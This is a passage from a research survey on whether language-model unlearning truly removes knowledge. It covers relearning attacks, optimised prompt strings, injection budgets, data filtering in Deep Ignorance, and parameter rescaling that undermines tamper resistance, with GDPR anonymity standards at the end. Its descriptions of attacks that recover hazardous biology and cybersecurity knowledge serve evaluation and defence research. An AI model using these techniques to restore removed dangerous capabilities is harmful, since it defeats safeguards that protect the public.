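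A bigger difficulty in applying the theorem to facts is that the proof builds its prompt from text that the bad component would produce. For disagreeableness, that means a few disagreeable sentences, which anyone can write. For a phone number, the obvious choice is text that states the number. Suppose a retrained model assigns equal probability to all ten billion ten-digit numbers. The natural logarithm of ten billion is about 23, well inside the range that Wolf and colleagues measured, so repeating the number a few times in a prompt should be enough to make the model state it, but whoever wrote that prompt would already have the number.

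The theorem is more informative when the attacker's sentences do not contain the secret. An unlearned model may have learned to respond as if it had no information about a person, while a component that contains that information survives with a very small weight. A few sentences about other aspects of the person's life could then increase that weight, and the model would output the secret. This would not work on a retrained model, which has no such component.

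### Saying it and holding it

All three arguments succeed against a standard that counts information as forgotten only if nobody can get the model to output it, but they are much weaker against a standard that requires the model to no longer hold the information.

In ununlearning, the user supplies the information. Shumailov and colleagues count whatever is in the prompt as part of a model's knowledge, so by their definition the model has the knowledge at that moment. That definition is reasonable for describing what a deployed system can do, but it doesn't match what people are asking for when they ask a company to delete their data. An attacker who types in a person's address and gets the same address back has learned nothing about the person.

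Inference from retained facts is a harder case, because a model that can still work out a fact unaided doesn't seem to have lost it, but a retrained model could work it out too. Wolf and colleagues' theorem, as applied to facts, is mainly an argument against suppression. They conclude that a method that weakens a behaviour without removing it isn't safe from hostile prompts, which is a reason to aim for removal.

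Łucki and colleagues consider an unlearning method to have failed if there is "at least one way" of recovering significant accuracy. This criterion needs a rule to distinguish recovering knowledge still in the model from supplying it from outside, because otherwise every capable model would fail. Researchers have proposed three such rules.

### Running the same attack on a retrained model

Measuring excess leakage removes most of the problem. Excess leakage is what an attack extracts from the unlearned model minus what the same attack extracts from a retrained model. It is zero for a secret that the user pastes into the prompt and for a fact that both models can infer.

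The control can completely change how a result looks. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested two attacks on small image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures. The first attack refits the classifier's last layer using pictures of every class, including the forgotten one. The second uses a linear map to translate the classifier's internal features into those of the original model. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class of handwritten digits after each attack.

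| Model | Last layer refitted | Features translated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Four unlearning methods | 96.8–98.5% | 84.1–96.5% |
| Retrained | 95.3% | 58.6% |

The refitting attack works almost as well on a classifier that never saw the class (last row), because features learned from the other digits are enough to recognise a new one. Its success therefore does not prove that unlearning failed. The translation attack recovers more from the unlearned models than from the retrained one, which is good evidence that they kept something. But the retrained model still reaches 58.6%, so much of the apparent recovery does not come from memory.

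Language models need the same control, because TOFU's retrained model leaked on 62% of questions within 128 samples in Reisizadeh and colleagues' test. But the comparison doesn't address Shumailov and colleagues' complaint that the retrained model can perform the forbidden act. Subtracting the retrained model's score removes that danger from the result.

### Limiting what the attacker may supply

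When nobody can afford a retrained model, an evaluator can instead ask whether the attack could have contained the answers. Feng and colleagues did this for the string of 100 tokens that Łucki and colleagues had placed before WMDP's biology questions. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 15 bits, and the whole string can carry

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

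Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits. For about 1,300 questions at 55% accuracy, they calculate

$$1{,}300\times 2\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430\ \text{bits}$$

The second figure is too high, which strengthens their case that the string had room for the answers. It charges 2 bits for every correct answer, although guessing gets a quarter of them right for free. A string that listed the answers to 490 of the 1,273 questions and left the rest to chance would reach 53.9%, the accuracy that the attack achieved, with only 980 bits. A cleverer code could do even better. For four equally likely options and an error rate $e$, the theoretical minimum per question is

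$$2-H(e)-e\log_2 3$$

where $H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. With $e=0.461$, this is 0.27 bits, or about 350 bits for the whole test. The string had more than four times the capacity it needed.

The string's capacity only limits how many answers it could hold, and the answers would still have had to get into it somehow. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on fewer than ten samples. The answers to ten four-option questions amount to 20 bits, enough to raise accuracy on the whole test by less than one percentage point. The optimisation also pulled the unlearned model's internal states towards those of the original model, which could answer the questions, but only while both models were processing those few samples, so it is very hard to see how this could have passed on the answers to hundreds of other questions. Given the string's capacity, the experiment did not rule out that the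 string contained answers, but this is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Feng and colleagues ran a control experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and seven of the test's questions. A string optimised on an overfitted copy of the model raised the ordinary version's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as evidence that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set.

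The same objection applies here, since the gain is about 177 questions and the string was optimised on seven. It seems more likely that the string helped a small model deal with the multiple-choice format, or brought out knowledge the model had but wasn't using. Optimising another string on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would help separate these explanations. If accuracy rose just as much, the overfitted copy would have contributed nothing.

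Whichever explanation is right, an evaluator who sees a similar rise in an unlearned model cannot assume it is recovered knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' attack produced a larger rise, 24 points, but on a different and much bigger model, so the difference between the two figures is not meaningful. Feng and colleagues also found that the recovered accuracy depended on the answer format. With the same attack string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

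They propose that evaluations should state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attacker may add. This gives a one-way rule. If an attack recovers more bits than it could have supplied, and the answers cannot be guessed or inferred, the excess must have come from the model. By the estimate above, a string of 23 tokens or fewer that reached 53.9% would have met this condition.

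The adversarial compression ratio applies the same idea to individual texts. It divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, so a high ratio means that the model supplies most of the content. When Feng and colleagues used prompt length to test Zephyr on hazardous questions, the results again depended on the format. When the model chose among four letters, both RMU and NPO made answers only slightly harder to elicit. When it had to write the answer, NPO tended to make it easier to elicit than before unlearning. Feng and colleagues recommend treating a positive result as strong evidence that the information is still there, and a negative one as inconclusive.

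A limit on bits doesn't deal with ununlearning, however. The very short prompt "A big, striped cat" lets the model answer many questions about tigers. The answers contain far more information than the prompt because the model works them out from the knowledge it kept. A bit count can't distinguish this from recovered memory; only comparison with a retrained model can.

### Training on some facts and testing others

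Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that needs neither a retrained model nor a count of bits. They start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its parameters should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from what they would have been if the organisation had been founded in 1949. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained parameters and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

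$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only when knowing one quantity tells an observer nothing about the other. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, so it sets aside everything that a model could infer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, and split it at random into $T$ and $V$. The developer unlearns both parts. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Because the facts are independent, training on $T$ can't teach the model the answers in $V$ and can only undo whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

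The experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, a filtered version of WMDP, and invented birthdays that the model was first taught. For each set, the attacker trained on 628 questions and was tested on 157. The WMDP filter, meant to remove questions that overlapped or tested a common skill, left only 785 of 3,260 questions. Most of the excluded questions were false positives, according to the paper.

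On the three sets of facts from ordinary training, every unlearning method failed. The unlearned models' accuracy on $V$ after the attack was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same extra training. This ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses, but correcting for them doesn't change the conclusion. If the original scored 65%, for example, 88% of that would be 57%, or about 80% of the original's margin over chance. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on questions it was supposed to retain, the attack still recovered most of the years.

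The test depends on the facts being independent, which is easy to get wrong. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it had never seen and who were supposed to have nothing in common with the first group. Deeb and Roger checked the birthdays for this problem by running the attack on a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, which is close enough to chance given that they picked the best of many training settings. They had no such model for the other three sets, so they relied on filtering and inspection for independence.

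The birthdays also gave a different result from the facts learned in ordinary training. RMU's model still recovered most of them, but the recovery rate for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers was below 35%, not far above guessing. An earlier version of the experiment had recovered the birthdays too, but a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared twice with different dates. The corrected result suggests that facts added by a short round of fine-tuning are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that teach invented facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

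Passing the test does not prove that the information is gone. Training on $T$ helps with $V$ only if the unlearning method hid both in a similar way, so a method that hid each fact separately might pass. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by training birthdays into the first half of the network and then using only the second half to suppress them, so the information was certainly still there. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. The attack's success here is reassuring, but a method designed to beat the test might hide information better.

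### What newer methods score

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation for the 88%. When Sondej and Yang made a model forget that the capital of France is Paris, the same changes weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. They think most unlearning damages general machinery that many facts share, and that training on any related facts repairs it. In 50 unlearning runs, the attack reversed only the forgetting that happened after the model's error on retained text had risen by 0.1%. They chose that threshold by trial and error, so it needs to be confirmed on other models. They also say that Deeb and Roger allowed this error to rise by 5%, but the limit in the earlier paper was a 5% drop in accuracy.

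The unlearning method CIR filters each update to remove patterns common to many texts, leaving changes specific to the target facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* combines CIR with changes along the minor directions of the model's internal representations. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts for Llama 3.1 8B, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Facts | No unlearning | RMU | RMU after attack | Combined method | Combined method after attack |
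|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After the attack, RMU's models had between 64% and 91% of the original's margin over guessing. For the combined method, the range was 4% to 20%. General knowledge hardly suffered, with MMLU scores within about one point of the original's 65.1%. (An even better cybersecurity result, 28.5%, appears only in the appendix. It came from combining CIR with Fan and colleagues' penalty on steepness.)

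This is a large improvement on 2024, but the numbers are uncertain because the test sets are small. The cybersecurity and biology sets contain 203 and 144 questions, and the test uses only the held-out fifth of each, about 41 and 29 questions. If 29 answers were marked right or wrong, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. The score is instead the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which is less noisy, but 26.4% is still not proof that all the knowledge is gone. The method also did less well on another model, Qwen3-8B, where cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 36.4%.

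They also tried an adaptive attack, which trains the unlearned model to match the original's internal activations on $T$. They call this a strictly stronger threat model, but it recovered less than ordinary retraining on cybersecurity (28.7%) and only slightly more on biology (28.0%), so the combined method has not yet faced an attack clearly stronger than the standard one. Other 2026 results are less encouraging. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that for methods in RMU's family, training on material from one hazardous subject, biology or cybersecurity, brought back forgotten knowledge of the other. Biology texts can hardly teach a model to write malware, so that knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning.

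It is therefore possible to meet a strict standard for factual knowledge. A model that never learned the birthdays came close to passing Deeb and Roger's test, models that only hide their knowledge fail it, and the best recent methods are approaching the level of guessing. But the test works only for separate facts that nobody could guess. Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover abilities such as coding, where practice on one part helps with the rest. Shumailov and colleagues want to prevent an ability of this kind. A model could lose every fact on a list about pathogens, pass the test, and still help a user who pastes a microbiology textbook into the prompt.

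## Deep Ignorance: testing forgetting against a stated attack budget

A worst-case standard requires every attack to fail, which nobody can observe. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that computer security in general has this problem, because a break-in shows that a system is insecure but no number of years without one shows that it is secure. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, yet nothing can refute the prediction that a thief will guess it, because that could still happen.

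Claims that a measure is necessary therefore cannot be refuted. To refute "a password must be long to be secure", someone would have to point to a short password that is secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. One successful attack on a system that uses a measure does refute the claim that the measure is sufficient.

### Which claim about forgetting is irrefutable

A single successful attack can refute a developer's claim that "no attack recovers this". Łucki and colleagues refuted it this way for RMU. A successful attack would also confirm a critic's claim that "the knowledge is still in there", meaning that some attack would bring it out. Failed attacks can neither confirm the developer's claim nor refute the critic's, because an attack that nobody has tried might succeed.

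Herley's charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to the critic's claim, not the developer's, although people usually make it against worst-case standards to defend unlearning methods. Critics can answer the charge by producing the attack, as Łucki and colleagues did. The developer's claim can be refuted, but if nobody has refuted it yet, that may only be because nobody has tested it properly.

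Herley's remedy is to state a time limit or the conditions under which a claim should hold. "A thief will guess this password within a year" can turn out false. The conditions have to be definite, and Herley gives "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of one that is too elastic to test. An attack budget replaces this phrase with a number. If $c(a)$ is the cost of an attack $a$, $b$ is the budget and $\epsilon$ is the leakage that the developer will accept, the claim becomes

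$$\max_{a:\,c(a)\le b} s(M,a)\le\epsilon$$

A successful attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the budget $b$. The critic's claim also becomes testable if the critic specifies an attack. For example, "A thousand steps of training on these documents will bring the knowledge back" is false if someone runs that training and the knowledge does not come back.

Even with a stated budget, the developer cannot prove that the model resists every attack within it. A realistic budget allows far too many attacks to try them all, and the statistical bounds from repeated sampling cover only one prompt at a time.

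### Ten thousand steps

The best-known test of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Instead of using unlearning, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the training data and trained language models from scratch. They wanted safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

The filter in Deep Ignorance starts with a list of key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. It flags any training document that contains at least two of the terms. The strong version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak version does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checks the flagged documents and discards only those that look hazardous, which removed 4.96% of that stage's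 documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some text more than once to match the unfiltered model's total. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with the unfiltered model and with two defences applied to it after training. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes hazardous text. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal states that would bring out the unwanted behaviour.

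Deep Ignorance also revises the WMDP biology test, because a model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer. One version drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

The main attack trained each model on the biology forget set. It made two passes over the documents, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times per model. They found no earlier attack on a language model of at least a billion parameters that used as many steps or examples.

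The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models with defences added afterwards. Before the attack, they also scored at chance on the second version of the test, with no visible loss of unrelated knowledge. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice version before the attack, but not once it began.

A milder attack gives better evidence about what knowledge the models contained. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on general Wikipedia text, which contains almost no information about biological weapons. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The knowledge that came back must already have been in the circuit-broken models.

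Filtering held up poorly in two tests. In the first, directly manipulating the filtered models' internal states raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The manipulation did not work on the second version of the questions, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. In the other, as Shumailov and colleagues had predicted, the filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions about biology papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

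The budget of 10,000 steps therefore applies only to attackers who don't put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract can also read it, so the model may add little. Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic, perhaps because writing toxic text doesn't require specialised facts, as virology does.

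### A model that never had the knowledge

Any capable model can learn biology from 300 million tokens of biology text, so an unlearned model that does well after such training may have learned the material from the attack. Łucki and colleagues addressed this problem by restricting the attacker's training data. Another approach is to run the same attack on a filtered model, which never learned the subject, and measure how long that model takes to learn it.

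Let $\tau(M,a)$ be the number of steps that attack $a$ needs to bring model $M$ up to a chosen score. The useful quantity is the ratio

$$\frac{\tau(M_u,a)}{\tau(M_r,a)}$$

with $M_u$ for the unlearned model and $M_r$ for the retrained one. A ratio near 1 means that the unlearned model has no head start. A ratio of 0.1 means that it learns the material ten times as fast as a model that has never seen it, presumably because much of it is still there.

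Unlearning after training doesn't produce a model that never saw the hazardous data, but O'Brien and colleagues trained one and published it, so other researchers can use it as a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training on harmless data, which ideally brings back none of the forgotten content in a model retrained without it, but tends to revive that content in an unlearned model.

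The filtered model is an approximate control because its filter discarded some ordinary biology and probably missed some hazardous text. If the model also lacks background knowledge, it will learn the hazardous material more slowly, which will make the defences compared with it look worse than they are.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, raise a more serious problem. They rescaled some of the parameters in the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The rescaling takes one pass over the parameters and needs no data. It leaves every output the same, up to rounding, but changes how quickly the model learns. They then trained the models on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs each.

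| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the model, which is somewhat stronger than the table supports. On held-out questions, the faster filtered model was six points behind the unfiltered one, although that gap is uncertain with only three runs. The comparison also uses a helpful rescaling for the filtered model and none for the unfiltered model, whereas an attacker would choose the best one for each. Finally, 293 steps is only about 3% of the original budget.

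The last row is the most important because it shows that slow relearning does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The model in that row had trained on all the hazardous text, yet it relearned about as slowly as the filtered model.

Removing information from a model also does not guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information between the parameters and the forgotten answer. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model whose internal representation contains no information about the answers but which learns them in a single training step. Because what a model holds and how fast it can learn are separate properties, an attack budget cannot by itself settle whether the model has forgotten. It measures how much effort it takes to get a capability, which is what matters for security.

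### What relearning costs

Researchers have since measured how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge in other models and subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because an article on another subject can contain a few sentences of medicine. One version of token filtering left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, and another replaced them with a placeholder. They then trained each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

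Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. The table shows how much training data was needed to match the unfiltered model, as a multiple of what a model unlearned with RMU needed.

| Experiment | Treatment | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Document filtering | 1.5 |
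| | Token filtering, tokens still readable | 3 |
| | Token filtering, tokens replaced | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Filtering out biology | 6.5 |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 7 |
| | Removable component | 7 |

Deep Ignorance found that document filtering beat circuit breaking by a factor of more than ten, but in two other experiments filtering beat RMU by factors of only 1.5 and about 7. The subjects, model sizes and filters all differ, so we can't assume that filtering is ten times more robust in general.

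Rathi and Radford also report that their best filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. This figure measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how much training an attack would need. When trained on medical papers, the filtered model caught up using 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model.

The attack budget also depends on model size. In their experiments, larger models needed less extra training as a share of the original training. For models of protein sequences, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models needed more total computation to undo filtering, although training on the removed proteins restored performance almost completely. So a budget measured on a small model can't simply be applied to a large one.

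Training can even make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model against medical text at intervals during pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up as a model with filtering alone. This is more resistance than the as-if-never-trained standard allows, since an observer could tell the two models apart by how they learn. For a developer who cares only about how much effort an attack takes, it is an improvement, provided it also holds against attackers who first rescale the model.

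### What could replace a hardness assumption

Cryptographers also define security by how much computation an attack would require. Their proofs for the usual methods of agreeing on a secret key show that breaking them would require solving a certain mathematical problem, which cryptographers assume without proof is too hard for any realistic computer. Herley considers such an assumption respectable because a successful attack would falsify it.

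An encryption designer can also greatly increase the computation an attack needs while adding little to the defender's own. One extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to search. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the defense took more computation than the attack. Filtering alone took an estimated 0.83% of training computation, roughly 15 times as much as the attack, which used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

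O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think obtaining good training data may be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That is a sensible guess but a weak basis for a guarantee, because once somebody shares such a dataset, the next attacker pays almost nothing for it. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

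The nearest equivalent of a hardness assumption would be a claim about learning, for example that no method can teach a model this subject with fewer than a certain number of tokens. Such a claim would be falsifiable, but there is little reason to expect it to last, because the AI industry wants models to learn more from less data, whereas few people gain from making large numbers easier to factor.

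In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model itself harder to retrain. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, which have to be smaller where the error changes sharply. Their method makes the error change more sharply without altering the model's outputs, which provably slows ordinary training. Applying it to a model with 20 billion parameters takes under 15 seconds. But they also prove that an attacker who knows enough about this method, or any of a broad class of similar defences, can restore fast training with resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. In cryptography, by contrast, a good scheme stays secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

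So no accepted assumption currently plays this role. A budget of 10,000 steps records what certain attacks did to certain models, and the true minimum number of steps may be much lower.

### Building in the means of removal

Filtering has to happen before training, when a developer may not know what people will later ask to have removed. Some researchers therefore design models with parts that can be switched off.

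To build the removable component in the table above, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only these parts. The model processed some of the other text with the reserved parts switched off, so it learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

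The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parts specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those parts too. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, up to 40% of the Spanish text went unlabelled, and the rest of the model learned no more from that text than an ordinary model would learn from 2% of it. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computation.

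This design needs a separate component for every subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the idea to about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer of the model has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Every article activates its own random selection of 100 neurons from the pool, determined by its title. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons, while facts from a single article collect in that article's selection. To forget an article, the operator stops using its selection.

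They tested this against a retrained model. With an article switched off, the model lost the facts that the retrained model also lacked and kept those that the retrained model could still infer. In a second experiment, they switched off the Harry Potter books and then trained the model on part of the text. It relearned at almost the same rate as a model that had never seen the books, so the ratio defined earlier was close to 1. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO relearned the material within ten steps.

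This is a very good result, but the tests used the switch, which does not delete anything. Someone with a copy of the model and the title of a forgotten article could work out which neurons belong to it and turn them back on. For a published model, the developer would have to set those neurons to zero permanently, which Ghosal and colleagues mention as an option. But articles share neurons, so deleting one article would also remove neurons that others use. Each deletion would remove 1.25% of the pool, and after 100 randomly chosen articles were deleted, the remaining articles would have lost an average of about 72% of their selected neurons.

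The developer also has to define the sources before training. If each source is an article, the model can't easily forget a person who appears in thousands of articles. Ghosal and colleagues leave requests to forget information spread across several sources as an open problem. Their largest model has one billion parameters.

### Matching the attacker to the deployment

A company that answers questions through a website faces different attackers from one that publishes its model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that the choice of method and test should depend entirely on which attacker the deployment has to withstand. Between black-box and white-box attackers it places gray-box ones, who lack full access but know something about the model's design or that somebody has applied unlearning to it. The survey considers this middle case the most relevant for open-source models, although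 most published evaluations assume a black box. (That seems too mild, since anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access.)

The survey also assigns a required level of forgetting to each kind of content. Private data, for example, needs weakened internal traces. But the kind of content doesn't determine what an attacker can do. Anyone can fine-tune a published model to try to recover a copyrighted novel, but attackers may be unable to fine-tune a model with hazardous knowledge if they can only reach it through a well-guarded website. An attack budget can match the deployment more closely. It can be a number of queries for a website, a number of training tokens if the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, and an amount of data and money if the company publishes the parameters. In the last case, the budget also has to allow for future attackers, because nobody can recall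 the copies.

The survey's view that unlearning hazardous knowledge requires *at least* equivalence to a retrained model is also a claim of necessity, and Herley shows that such claims are irrefutable. To refute this one, someone would have to observe that a model is secure without meeting the standard. A claim that a model withstood a named attack within a stated budget can be refuted by observation.

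Whether a weakness matters can depend on the setting. Filtered models can still use hazardous information given in the prompt, which is a risk if the model is public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model private could use this ability by giving trusted researchers access to a database of the removed material, while other users get only the filtered model.

### When the budget is public

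An attack budget goes out of date as attackers get cheaper computers, better data and better methods. The rescaling of the *Deep Ignorance* models came only 14 months after their release. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can repeat the tests and withdraw the claim, but for a published model, a new test can only show that the old claim no longer holds.

Publishing a budget also encourages developers to tune their methods to it, which would be easy to do, even by accident, because results depend so much on the details of the attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tests the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* at several learning rates, which control the size of each training step. At the lowest rate, accuracy on hazardous biology was only 30.7% after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it reached 63.8%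 after about 66 steps. A developer who reported only the first result would appear to have a strong defence.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, provide an example from image models. They propose a score for how slowly a model relearns, and designed an unlearning method to raise it. The score adds up the model's remaining error over the whole course of relearning:

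$$\int_0^\infty \big[\,\text{error}(t)-\text{final error}\,\big]\,dt$$

Their analysis assumed plain gradient descent, and the method did well on image classifiers trained with it. When they applied it to an image generator and used Adam, a more common training algorithm, the score fell by about 4% compared with the methods they had started from, which is a small effect but in the wrong direction. Damaging the model also raises the score, because a model that starts with a larger error has more error to add up.

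Evaluators can limit how much developers tune their methods to the test by letting the attacker choose the settings. Rathi and Radford did this when they picked, for each model, the learning rate that undid the filtering fastest. Evaluators can also keep some attacks unpublished, and report accuracy at many attack budgets so that developers have no single threshold to aim at. These precautions make results harder to compare and repeat, whereas fixed tests like TOFU were attractive partly because they made both easy.

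Claims without a stated budget have the same weaknesses, only hidden, so neither objection is a reason to go back to them. But choosing a budget still means making a judgement about attackers. Although a successful attack can show that a budget was too low, no observation can show that it was higher than necessary. Herley warns that requirements of this kind tend only to grow.

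## European data protection law: extraction by means reasonably likely to be used

European data protection law already includes a judgement about attackers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If a hospital removes the names from its records, a determined investigator may still be able to identify some of the patients. Almost no dataset would count as anonymous if identification had to be impossible, but a test that considered only casual readers would leave patients exposed to anyone who made a modest effort to identify them.

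Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, sets a standard between the worst case and the average case. Whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used", either by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by another person. Regulators and judges have to assess these means by objective factors, such as cost, time and the available technology. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that a means doesn't count if the law prohibits the identification, or if the effort in time, cost and labour would be so disproportionate that the real risk is insignificant.

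The "means reasonably likely to be used" test works like an attack budget stated in words instead of numbers. Its exception for prohibited means is odd from a security point of view, because a ban on identifying people is unlikely to deter a thief.

### Insignificant for any data subject

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) finds that a model's parameters can retain personal information even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood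 that someone obtains such data through queries, "intentionally or not".

Both have to be insignificant "for any data subject", which here means any person whose data went into the training. (The executive summary leaves these words out, but they are in the paragraph that sets the test.) Let $s_i(M,a)$ be the leakage about person $i$ under attack $a$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the means reasonably likely to be used. The condition is then roughly

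$$\max_i\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{R}}\;s_i(M,a)\le\epsilon$$

This condition is a worst case over people and over the attacks in $\mathcal{R}$, but not over every possible attacker. Suppose the training data covers ten million people, and an easy prompt reveals the home address of one of them. The average leak rate over people is 0.00001%, but the model is not anonymous. JensUn's score and leak@k both average over facts, so a low score on either would not show that a model meets the condition. To show that, a developer would need the result for the most exposed person.

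The EDPB gives no value for $\epsilon$. "Likelihood" could mean the chance that an attack succeeds when tried, or the chance that anyone ever tries one and succeeds. The Court's emphasis on the real risk fits the second meaning better. If that meaning is right, a model that answers a billion queries a day needs a much lower leak rate than one with a hundred users.

The EDPB's approach is stricter than most unlearning benchmarks in several ways. Extraction can be probabilistic, so testing only with greedy decoding is not enough. Inaccurate information can also count as personal data. If a model stops giving a patient's true diagnosis and invents another one, a benchmark may count this as successful forgetting, but the output is still a claim about that patient's health. The EDPB also lists membership inference among the attacks to test, and wants regulators to consider direct access to the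 model as well as queries.

Another paragraph sets a stricter test, under which regulators should have evidence that nobody using reasonable means can extract personal data from the model or get it to produce output relating to people in the training set. Read literally, a chatbot would fail this test if it could give a famous politician's date of birth, so hardly any general-purpose chatbot could count as anonymous. Unlearning one person's data would not change that, because the model would still hold data about many others. Applying the test only to the person who asked for deletion seems a natural extension, but the EDPB wrote it for whole models.

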